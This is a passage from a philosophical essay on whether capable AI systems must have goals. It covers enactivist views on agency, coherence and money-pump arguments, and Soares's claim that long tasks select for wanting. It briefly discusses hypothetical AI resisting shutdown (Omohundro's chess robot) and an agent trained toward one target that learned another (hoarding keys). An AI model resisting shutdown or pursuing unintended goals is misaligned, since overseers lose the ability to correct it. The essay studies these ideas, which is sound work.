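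The bacterium in the table must be one whose swimming depends on its metabolism. A bacterium that swam towards some chemical by fixed reflex, whether or not the chemical did it any good, would satisfy the third condition much less clearly, because the norm has to come from what keeps that particular system going.

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that agency requires a network of processes in which each depends on others and would run down if cut off from them. They suggest that social habits or patterns of activity in the brain can form such a network, as chemical reactions can. On their account, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary.

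### Requirements for a machine

Froese and Ziemke turned similar ideas into two design principles for AI. First, a system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description. Second, it must actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a "viability constraint", a limit it has to stay within.

Engineers can already work on the second principle by choosing a limit themselves and studying how a robot keeps to it. But Froese and Ziemke deny that such a limit gives the robot a point of view. They discuss an imaginary robot, proposed by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that it must stay on one half of the table. If the robot crossed into the other half, it would fail by the experimenter's standard, but nothing would have gone wrong for the robot.

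The first principle is so demanding that they call it the "hard problem of enactive AI". An engineer who specifies a robot's parts has already decided what the robot is. Artificial evolution has the same problem, because somebody has to specify the individuals that the program varies and selects. Engineers would instead have to design surroundings in which an agent formed itself, then hope it behaved as they wanted.

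A self-producing machine is supposed to be more robust. An ordinary self-regulating device keeps a few quantities stable but does not maintain the part that regulates them. The thermostat with the stuck thermometer, for example, cannot repair the thermometer. A system that produced all of its parts would also renew its regulator. This connects self-production to competence more usefully than the general remark that living things have a stake. But it does not make self-production necessary, because a householder can replace the thermometer.

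Froese and Ziemke also repeat an awkward question from the cognitive scientist David Kirsh: if the same failure can call for different remedies on different occasions, how does a system that registers only that things are going badly choose the right one? A person with a stomach ache knows that something is wrong, but she can't tell from the pain alone whether to rest or go to hospital. Froese and Ziemke offer only first steps towards an answer. Concern may explain why a system looks for a remedy, but the system needs some other way to find the right one.

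They want to explain natural minds, and they allow that what current robots lack might not matter to an engineer. A machine that cares about nothing could therefore do its job well even if it is a poor model of an animal.

### Jaeger's case against algorithms

Jaeger argues that an algorithm whose instructions and goals come from people cannot have general intelligence, a claim about competence that Froese and Ziemke avoid. He defines general intelligence to include setting one's own goals. He starts from the fact that an organism manufactures itself. Its first goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep doing so, and it acts on its surroundings to succeed. An algorithm gets its instructions, data, measure of success and computer from people, so whatever it does is on somebody's behalf. Jaeger thinks language models only appear to be an exception, because their task of continuing text is so broad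 that it is easy to forget someone set it.

Putting the algorithm in a robot would not change Jaeger's mind. The software did not make the robot's sensors and motors, and engineers had to write the rules that connect it to them. A cell has no such division. Its genes specify enzymes, some of which are needed to read the genes, and the enzymes fold into working shapes only in chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. To match this, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. Jaeger grants that programs can imitate self-production, as simulations of self-reproducing automata have done since John von Neumann's work, but he doubts that any imitation could capture everything a living system can do.

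He adds that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm indefinitely without affecting how it performs, whereas a cell has to spend energy to persist. But fertility clinics keep embryos frozen for years, with their chemistry almost at a standstill, and some grow into children after thawing. An enactivist can reply that an embryo's life is still precarious once it has thawed. That seems fair, but it implies that what matters is how a system works while it is active. Being able to switch a machine off and on again is then only weak evidence that it can't care.

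The larger difficulty is Jaeger's emphasis on where goals come from. The origin of a goal may decide whose goal it is, but it does not by itself affect how well a system pursues it. A bacterium inherited the machinery behind its attraction to sugar from ancestors that natural selection had shaped, and Jaeger himself says that goal-directed behaviour often comes about in this way. He could answer that natural selection is not an agent and has no purposes for the bacterium to serve. But suppose a freak accident assembled an exact copy of a delivery robot, program included. Nobody would have given the copy its goals, and it would deliver parcels as well as the original.

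Jaeger could fall back on the claim that the organism's goal serves the organism. This makes better sense of the enactivist view, but it leaves much unexplained about how a competent person gets from that first goal to everything else they do. People translate poems and prove theorems, and a firefighter will risk her life for a stranger. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for such cases, since they say that norms can belong to psychological and cultural forms of life as well as to the body's upkeep. But if norms can be acquired in this way, an enactivist who denies that machines can be competent has to show that only a living being could acquire them or use them to judge what is relevant, and Jaeger's argument from self-production does not show this.

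### Does self-maintenance create purposes?

The argument so far assumes that self-maintenance gives the organism itself a purpose. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, deny that autopoiesis supports even this. They point out that Maturana described living things as he would any other natural phenomenon, without goals and without anything being good or bad for them. On their reading, enactivists add the purposes by adopting an "existentialist" attitude inspired by Jonas and, through him, by Heidegger. Enactivists reason that people find values and purposes in their own experience of being alive, and ask why other living things should lack them.

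What a bacterium senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses. Enactivists emphasise that this loop has no beginning or end. Villalobos and Ward argue that the circular form of the process therefore cannot be what directs the bacterium at the sugar, because a circle does not point at anything, as an arrow does. An observer who views the bacterium from its surroundings will naturally see it as aimed at those surroundings.

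Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame, like the bacterium, responds to some things in its surroundings and not to others. The flame needs oxygen to keep burning, and argon contributes nothing. The flame's chemistry determines which gases keep it burning, much as a bacterium's metabolism determines what counts as food, but nobody concludes that the flame values oxygen or is looking for it.

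Adaptivity is the enactivists' best answer to the candle example, though Villalobos and Ward mention it and choose not to examine it. A bacterium changes direction when it runs short of sugar, whereas a flame short of oxygen dims and goes out. Jaeger similarly distinguishes organisms from flames and hurricanes. All of them sustain themselves by using up energy, but organisms also use that energy to build structures, such as enzymes and membranes, that channel the process and keep it going. The flame therefore does not meet the enactivists' full set of conditions.

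Villalobos and Ward can still ask why combining conditions that each lack purpose should produce it. In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands raise a similar question about adaptivity. An adaptive organism is supposed to evaluate its own condition. If each evaluation is a change in the organism that also needs evaluating, there is a regress. If a blind mechanism does the evaluating, the regress stops, but they ask whether anything worth calling a mind is left.

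An enactivist should accept that the mechanism is blind. Tumbling when the sugar runs low is already regulation, without an inner judge, and it succeeds or fails depending on whether the bacterium survives. Things can therefore go well or badly for a bacterium in a defensible sense. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) defends a position of this kind, arguing that self-maintaining systems bring norms and goals into a world that otherwise contains only laws and equilibria.

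Yet something can be bad for a system without mattering to it the way a child's crying matters to a parent. Drought is bad for a tree, but most people would hesitate to say that the tree minds. The enactivist argument has to show how things come to matter to a system, beyond being good or bad for it, and for this it relies on Jonas's appeal to what life is like from within. That appeal has some force for dogs and perhaps for fish, but for bacteria it is little more than an analogy. It also doesn't show that a nonliving system couldn't come to care in some other way.

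Even researchers who share the tradition's interest in biology often doubt this step. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues report that the idea that life and mind are continuous has recently lost support in cognitive science. Radical enactivists such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin keep the biological norms but drop the claim that simple organisms find meaning in anything. On their view, a fly can avoid an obstacle because evolution has tuned its responses, even though the obstacle means nothing to the fly. Followers of Maturana go further and think an organism's behaviour appears directed only because of how humans see it. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues take no position on whether simple organisms have minds, but note that robots and simulated creatures already behave intelligently without being alive.

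The part of the argument that best survives these objections is that self-maintenance might explain how organisms came to hold on to an end, as Spivak's carer does, when the measure of it goes wrong. But if evolution made signals such as hunger hard to override, as Spivak thinks, it did so by selecting among many individuals according to how they actually fared. That kind of selection does not obviously require the individuals to build their own bodies.

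### All machines, or only present ones?

Jaeger's conclusion covers every program on a conventional digital computer, however large, because he thinks agency depends on how a system is organised, not on its size. He leaves open that people could one day make an agent, but he bets that it would happen in a biological laboratory.

Other enactivists are more open to the idea that a system could be an agent without being alive. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues do not mention being alive, and uses the enactivist approach to argue that groups and human-machine systems can be autonomous agents. Barandiaran and Moreno trace norms to metabolism but also draw lessons for robotics. They hold that adaptivity needs a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the processes it regulates but still belongs to the same self-maintaining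 whole. An engineer could try to build something like that, and some researchers have proposed machines that regulate their own condition or can die.

Software alone is a harder case. Froese and Ziemke describe enactivists as divided over whether a computer model of a self-producing system would itself be self-producing. A simulated cell may repair its simulated membrane, but the computer underneath keeps running whether or not the repair succeeds. If precariousness has to be physical, as Jonas's reasoning suggests, the simulated cell has nothing at stake. If it is enough that a pattern would vanish unless its own activity sustained it, a program might be precarious. Barandiaran and colleagues' allowance for self-sustaining habits points toward this second view.

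On either reading, the enactivist conditions imply that a language model running in a data centre that people power and repair is not an autonomous agent, and perhaps that it cannot care. Whether they also imply that it cannot be generally competent depends on the link between relevance and concern, and the biology of self-maintenance does not strengthen that link.

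## Do coherence arguments show that capable systems have goals?

The best-known theoretical argument on the AI-risk side starts from the fact that inconsistent choices are wasteful. A utility function gives every outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it. A coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose choices fit no single utility function exposes itself to avoidable losses. A very capable machine would presumably avoid such losses, so some AI-risk theorists have concluded that it would act as if it were maximising something, and would therefore have goals in the sense of behavioural wanting. This argument does not rely on life or survival, and the machine need not have any stake of its own in the result.

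### Paying to travel in a circle

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose she is in Memphis with $10, a ticket between any two of the cities costs $1, and she would pay more than $1 to act on each preference. She goes to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, where she arrives with $7. She is $3 poorer and back where she started, and because she still prefers Chicago to Memphis, she has a reason to set off again.

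Philosophers call this a money pump. In most versions a trader collects the payments, but here the traveller loses her money without anyone trying to cheat her. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), tells the story with pizza toppings. He calls such behaviour a "dominated strategy", because some other strategy, such as staying at home, is certain to do better. No set of numbers fits the traveller's preferences, since Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York a higher one than Chicago, and Chicago a higher one than Memphis. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would have saved her the $3, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one ranking over another.

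### Expected utility

A ranking is enough for choices between certain outcomes, but most decisions involve chance. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the usual treatment with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Multiplying each result by its probability and adding gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet is worth £3 on average. Expected utility theory applies the same calculation to utilities instead of pounds, and uses the agent's own degrees of belief as the probabilities. The expected utility of an act *a* is:

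EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a), added up over every possible state of the world s

Cr(s) is how likely the agent thinks state s is, and U(s, a) is the utility of doing a in that state. Suppose a man thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. Staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10 for him, getting wet has a utility of 0, and carrying an umbrella has a utility of 7 whatever the weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, which is less than 7, so he should take the umbrella.

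In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The axioms apply to prospects, which are outcomes with probabilities attached.

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
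- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when it is low enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative to both is the same.

Mathematicians call this a representation theorem. An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it were calculating expected utilities, although it may never do any arithmetic. These utilities only describe the agent's choices, so doubling them all makes no difference.

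The theorem isn't about losses, so turning it into a coherence argument requires showing that breaking each axiom leads to losses. The traveller example illustrates this for transitivity. For independence, Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

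Yudkowsky then turns these preferences into a money pump. A player faces a coin toss and a switch that starts at A. If the coin lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets $1 million for certain with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. Before the toss, A gives her a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, A now offers $1 million for certain, so she pays another cent to move the switch back. She has then spent two cents to return the switch to where it started. If the coin lands heads, she has still wasted the first cent.

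Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only a weaker argument for continuity, for reasons Bales explains. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some dreadful outcome, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without limit. The agent gets a slightly lower risk for its penny, so this isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look unwise.

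### From the theorem to the machine

Omohundro used these results to predict what advanced AI would be like. He argued that competitors in a market and rival species in evolution punish irrational behaviour only when they are in a position to exploit it. An AI that could rewrite its own program would look for all its weaknesses, including ones nobody had yet exploited, and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. It would end up as a "rational economic agent" with a clearly defined utility function. He expected even a chess-playing robot of this kind to stop people from switching it off, because it could not win games while off.

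Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the machine rewriting itself. He considers a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. If nobody can find an improvement like this, his decisions will look as though he had put a fixed price on a life, perhaps $500,000, even if he has never thought of such a figure or finds the idea repugnant.

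By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky suggests that people should by default expect an advanced AI to look roughly like an expected-utility maximiser. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that people would probably not notice the remaining mistakes of a machine much cleverer than they are, because it could have spotted and corrected any that they could see. This is a reasonable point about how the machine would appear, but it doesn't yet establish that its behaviour would look like the pursuit of a goal.

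### The twitching robot

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that maximising expected utility is compatible with any behaviour. One of his examples is a robot that just twitches, which could be a random number generator wired to motors. A utility function can assign 1 point to whatever the robot would do next, given the history so far, and 0 to anything else. If the robot twitches left, right and left over three seconds, it scores 3 out of 3, and no other behaviour could have scored more. If it breaks down in the fourth second, breaking down earns the point for that second. A utility function can also be defined over whole histories, with 1 for every history that the robot's behaviour would produce and 0 for the rest.

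This robot is a perfect maximiser. Nobody can exploit it in the sense that coherence arguments require, because it has no wish that a trader could frustrate. Yet it has no goal in any ordinary sense. Shah distinguishes it from a robot that tries to twitch as much as possible, which could be dangerous because it might gather resources to keep itself twitching.

The construction works because the theorem leaves open what counts as an outcome. The traveller's choices make no sense if outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, such as being in Memphis with $7. But if outcomes are whole histories, she may have wanted a tour of three cities and thought $3 a fair price. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes this point with someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home, without being money-pumped. Bales gives a similar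 reading of an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. It may want different foods at different times.

Shah also considers how the theorem would apply in a world without chance, where a machine could predict everything. Continuity and independence would have almost nothing to apply to, so the main remaining requirement would be that the machine's choices are transitive. A powerful machine with bad goals would presumably be just as dangerous there as in our world, but it would be strange to infer from transitivity alone that a machine was going to take over.

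Shah thought it fairly likely that people will build machines with goals, because of what they want from machines and how they make them. His complaint was that people credited the theorem with a conclusion that depends on other assumptions. Omohundro's lecture supports this complaint, because he defines an intelligent system from the start as one that is trying to accomplish some goal. Yudkowsky likewise stipulates that his administrator wants to save lives, and acknowledges that logic alone does not prove that the administrator must want this.

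The twitching robot is not competent at anything, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that general competence requires behavioural wanting. Shah imagined a more intelligent version whose accurate understanding of the world has no effect on what it does, but it would not succeed at any tasks either. Competence may therefore still require goals, although Shah's objection shows that the theorem does not prove it.

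### Shorter descriptions

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed something. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), he proposed that a system is goal-directed when treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. A program that predicts the twitching robot could print "twitch" again and again. A longer program could model the whole universe, compare the consequences of every possible movement, and select the one that scores highest on Shah's artificial utility function, but its predictions would be no better. Treating a chess program as a maximiser is more useful, because a person who wants to guess its next move will usually do better to ask what would help it win than to work through its code by hand.

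This proposal improves on the bare theorem because it counts the complexity of the utility function against the explanation. Shah's function has to contain a complete description of the robot's behaviour, so it explains nothing. The proposal is also close to Dennett's test of whether talk of beliefs and desires helps explain a system.

Shah replied that this account counts too many things as goal-directed to identify dangerous machines. Many people without technical training understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops are trying to do something, but they have no reason to fear that their laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to the version in which goal-directedness depends on who is predicting the system. It doesn't apply to Fernandez's other version, in which goal-directedness depends on the shortest program that would predict the system, because that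 program doesn't depend on what laptop owners know.

A commenter on Fernandez's post objected that finding out whether the maximiser model gives the best predictions would require knowing a good deal about how the system behaves, and that anyone who knew that much could probably tell directly whether it was likely to deceive people. Fernandez also thought that people would do best to model most systems more intelligent than themselves as maximisers or something close, but he left the argument for this, the most important step, for another occasion. His definition makes the claim about capable systems clearer but gives little reason to believe it.

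### A force towards goals

Grace, who wrote for the research group AI Impacts, defends a weaker conclusion than the one Shah attacked. She agrees that his twitching robot is logically possible, but thinks it matters more which sorts of machine are likely. A consideration can make some behaviour more probable without ruling anything out. She also thinks that an observer can rationalise behaviour as coherent even when the agent is in conflict with itself.

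She illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there. The other couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both couples are behaving the same way, but the quarrelling couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off. Similarly, an agent's conflicting preferences can lead it to change, even though somebody could invent a utility function that fits everything it has done so far.

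Her more realistic case is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. The program may simply prefer that sequence of deals. But if it is weighing the user's money against a better membership, and doing so inconsistently, its preference for saving the user money gives it a reason to change how it chooses. Its makers have a similar reason to correct it, and a more consistent competitor might replace it.

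Grace expects such corrections to make an agent more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate such as twelve, and is much less likely to come to value one particular sequence of trades. It will also waste less, as a company does when it stops rotating chief executives who reverse each other's plans.

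Grace is cautious about how much this shows. People still make the inconsistent choices in Allais's puzzle, even though the same pressure toward consistency could have acted on them for hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions under which an agent would make itself more consistent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to be worth attention. It must also respond by becoming more consistent, rather than deciding that the whole series of exchanges was good because each one was.

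Replying to Grace, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a probabilistic version of the argument does not address the main problem, which is that nobody has explained what it means for a real machine to be a coherent maximiser. Shah's objection applies again if preferences are just patterns in behaviour, and if they are something inside the machine, someone has to say what that is. Grace's closest attempt at this is a footnote saying that a preference tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which Ngo pointed out is again a description of behaviour.

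Ngo compared utility with health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that doctors should use something like health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that the concept might help with that decision, but he was worried about using it to understand or build the organ.

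Ngo is right that Grace has no theory of what preferences are, but her argument still has some force. People don't need a theory of desire to see that a quarrelling couple will not stay parked forever. A theory matters more for machines, because people can't use their own experience to tell whether a given network contains anything like the couple's two wishes.

Shah and Grace disagreed less than it first seemed. Shah questioned the step from being intelligent to having any goals at all, while Grace had assumed that some weak goals were already present. In their exchange, she described a gradient from no goals to strong ones, with a force that pulls systems towards the strong end. She thought the force probably did not exist for systems with no goals and that its strength elsewhere was unclear, and Shah basically agreed.

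### Preferences with gaps

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged an earlier step in the argument. AI-risk theorists had often cited "coherence theorems" according to which an agent either maximises expected utility or is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found none that establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument for expected utility, does concern them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

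Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness even though it has to do something when faced with two options, because it can lack a preference in two ways. Someone offered two pots of $10 will be indifferent, so adding a dollar to one pot will make her prefer it. If she is offered a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, she may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not give her one, in which case her preferences have a gap.

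No utility function can represent such a gap. If the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg plus a dollar would have more utility than the album, and she would prefer it, but she doesn't. If they had different utilities, she would have preferred one of them to begin with.

A trader might try to money-pump her. She starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, which she has no preference against. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against that either, so she may accept and end up with the egg and a dollar less. But her preferences didn't require either trade. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg, she refuses to pay a dollar to get it back and keeps the album. She loses nothing by her own standards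 and never acts against a preference.

Thornley holds that this policy protects an agent against every pump aimed at completeness. He also proves that the policy never requires the agent to change its preferences or act against them, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so Thornley says they don't work against this agent either. Gustafsson has a pump for completeness that is supposed to leave the agent no other rational choice, but it relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. Thornley's agent also takes into account the options it has given up, and he sees no reason why an advanced machine could not do the same, whether or not rationality requires it.

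Shah replied that Thornley's claim about theorems was too strong. Every theorem has premises, and it is easy to prove that an agent that can't be money-pumped has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted that result but said it was far from showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Both held that an argument for AI risk needs a separate reason to expect goals. Another critic found completeness quite reasonable and asked for an example of a powerful, useful system without it. Others suggested a machine for which comparing every pair of options would take too much computation, or one that had learned human values along with their gaps.

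Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purposes, because he wants only a model that predicts what an AI will do, whereas Thornley asks how it will decide. This difference matters less than it might seem, because someone who saw the woman with the album refuse the cheaper egg could describe her as preferring the album. They would only have to add that she might not have refused if she had never owned the egg. Thornley has since proposed, in 2024 and 2025, that designers deliberately build preferential gaps into AI so that it will not resist shutdown.

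### Is it worth being unexploitable?

Even if breaking an axiom always exposed an agent to loss, a capable machine might accept the risk. Bales points to company boards that decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three directors prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board has the same circular preferences as the traveller, yet companies run by such boards survive fierce competition. Either hardly anyone exploits these preferences, or the advantages of voting outweigh the losses.

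Perfect consistency is also less useful than it looks. Fraudsters seldom need victims with circular preferences, because they can lie to people whose preferences are consistent. An investor who knows more about a company can take money from a perfectly coherent investor who knows less. Developers who want a more capable system may therefore gain more by improving its knowledge of markets than by looking for cycles in its preferences.

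Omohundro's self-repairing machine has a further problem. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that instead prefers A to C. The successor will pay to replace C with A, which is worse by the original machine's preferences. Bales does not think this settles what the machine would do, but it means that becoming consistent has a drawback by the machine's own standards.

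Bales still thinks a modest version of the argument can survive. Pressure to perform well will probably make AI systems somewhat more consistent, especially in situations they often meet or where others are likely to exploit them. But to predict anything about how the systems will behave, researchers must also restrict the utility functions they consider. They might argue, for instance, that an AI will have a simple goal with no limit in time or space, such as winning as many games of chess as possible. Most of the information about the AI's behaviour then comes from the assumption about its goals. He suggests that working out which goals AI systems are likely to have may sometimes be more useful than formally modelling how they decide.

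### What the argument takes for granted

Philosophers still disagree about which departures from expected utility leave an agent worse off. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) defends agents that drop independence, arguing that they need not be exploitable because they judge a whole course of events at once and that judgement stays the same throughout. Such an agent could pay a cent to move Yudkowsky's switch to B and then leave it there when the coin landed tails. In the same month, Adam Elga and Johan Gustafsson argued in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (2026) that, under very general conditions, one can money-pump any agent whose choices depend on whether it knows the odds. One example is someone who would rather bet on an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour she is betting on.

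The agent that leaves the switch alone and Thornley's agent with the album both avoid being money-pumped by letting their plans or their past affect what they do now. Shah's robot is the extreme case, since its utility function ranks only complete histories. A money pump can exploit only an agent that ignores how it got where it is and cares about the result, such as which city it is in and how much money it has. But an agent that cares about such results, and acts on that concern, already has something very like a goal.

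In a later exchange under Shah's original post, one participant objected that nobody should take preferences for whole histories seriously, because training that grades a machine on later outcomes would penalize strategies that run in circles. Another agreed that this was a sound argument and noted that developers were already training models this way. But he pointed out that consistency makes the machine dangerous only after something makes outcomes matter to it. In this argument, the training does that rather than the theorems.

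Coherence arguments therefore describe constraints on systems that already have preferences about outcomes, and give some reason to expect those systems to pursue their preferences more consistently as they improve. They do not show that competence creates preferences in a system that had none. In his exchange with Grace, Shah doubted whether GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could accurately be described as caring about anything. Researchers have since begun to measure how consistent the choices of newer models are, but a high score would not show where the preferences came from. Soares's claim that success at long tasks is accompanied by wanting has to rest on what those tasks require and what training on them selects for.

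## Do training and long tasks produce systems that behave as if they want things?

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares expects machines to acquire behavioural wanting as they become good at long tasks, because such tasks involve unexpected obstacles. During the building of a bridge, for example, the steel may arrive late, or the ground may be softer than the survey showed. Nobody can foresee all such obstacles, so no fixed plan contains the right response to each. A machine that gets the bridge built anyway has to keep finding new routes to the same result. Soares calls such a machine a "robust generalist wrench-remover", after the idiom of throwing a wrench into a plan. A machine that switched to a new target after every setback would seldom reach its original one.

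In an earlier comment, Soares argued that for hard tasks, people could not avoid building such a machine by asking for a complete plan at the start, to inspect and carry out themselves, because the plan would be too big. A biologist writing down a whole research programme in advance would have to list every possible result of her first experiment, choose a follow-up for each, and continue in the same way through every branch. Some results would force her to rethink what she was studying, so the plan would have to contain that rethinking for a great many results that never came up. It is far easier to employ a biologist who waits for the actual results and thinks about those. Similarly, no chess program can list all its moves before the game, because the right moves depend on the opponent's replies.

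The machine could still help by proposing a plan that includes running a reasoning system during the work, or by taking in new observations at each step and suggesting only the next move. Either way, something has to keep directing the work until the task is done, though it need not be the machine alone.

### Why planning beats memorised responses

Steering of this kind could have appeared gradually. *The Road to Wanting*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, roughly ranks examples from least to most steering, starting with a rock that rolls downhill but does nothing to avoid getting stuck. If the rock kept changing course to get round ravines, people would start to say it wanted to reach the valley. A thermostat does steer, but it cannot predict what will happen, compare possible actions or learn from the result. The digger wasp that stopped inspecting her burrow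 seemed to learn from failure, although Yudkowsky and Soares allow that she may only have had slightly less rigid reflexes than the other wasp.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare spiders with beavers. A spider may have about fifty thousand neurons for everything it does, so its recipe for a web probably consists of detailed instructions such as "turn left here". A beaver has a much larger brain, with room for a broad aim such as stopping a leak. It can perhaps picture what more twigs would do in a particular place. If the first twigs are rotten and break, it can learn to expect the same of similar-looking twigs and fetch a different sort. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are speculating about beavers and that some insects may do the same.

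The beaver in this description has a world-model, which is something inside it that lets it predict the results of its actions. It also does consequentialist planning, which means it searches for actions that it predicts will bring about a target outcome. The two drivers show why natural selection or training would favour this combination. The driver who memorises turns needs 380 lists to get from any of twenty places to any other, and one closed street could spoil dozens of them. The driver with a street map marks the closure and plans again.

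A process that tests drivers on many journeys, including new ones, will therefore favour whatever leads them to learn the map. It can improve their planning gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, because brains use a lot of energy, a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's if extra flexibility had brought no benefit until it reached the human level.

This pressure is stronger when the tests are more varied. A driver who makes the same trip every day has little use for a map, and spiders still do well with their recipes. A large neural network can also memorise far more than a spider can. The argument is strongest for tasks so varied that no system could store a response to each, and general competence means success at tasks like these.

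### Selection by developers

The selection that matters for AI is partly deliberate. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another page of the book's online material, considers whether developers could make an AI that does what people ask and no more, as a screwdriver stops turning when someone puts it down. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "passivity is in tension with usefulness". When models behaved lazily, companies retrained them to try harder, and a task such as developing a medical cure requires even more initiative.

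The AI researcher Steven Byrnes described the same pressure in a later review of Soares's post. Investors who want a model to found and run a company see its failure to pursue long-term goals on its own as a defect, and they pay engineers to fix it. If the engineers succeed, people who worry about AI can no longer take comfort in that limitation.

Boudry objects that AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. He quotes Drexler's observation that machine learning selects parameters, architectures and training procedures, not whole systems that have to survive. A moth whose markings fool predators tends to leave more offspring, but a language model's future copies don't depend on whether it deceives somebody after its release. Boudry also notes that companies increasingly combine many specialised models that start up for a brief job and then stop, so there is no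 lasting entity to have a drive.

These are good reasons to doubt that training will give AI a general urge to survive. But Soares's argument requires only that training select for finishing tasks, and domestication can do that. Breeders developed collies for human purposes, and a working collie will keep gathering sheep however they scatter. Some collies also try to herd children, which breeders did not intend.

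### Wanting something other than the trained target

Soares makes a separate claim in his post about tendencies like the collie's, for which he says he gives even less argument. A machine may need to want something to do well at the target X on which people train it, but it need not want X. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants. Those humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them, which in their original surroundings led to many descendants. Once people invented birth control, it became clear that descendants had never been their goal. Soares expects that an AI's own target will likewise be "a tangled web of correlates" of what its programmers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares gave the claim its own chapter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For".

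AI research has produced small examples of this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such errors will grow as systems become more advanced. He thinks that training on a wider range of situations makes them rarer, and that a model trained on text about nearly every area of human life is unlikely to confuse keys with chests. When he described the case to GPT-4o, its response explained that hoarding keys would be a mistake.

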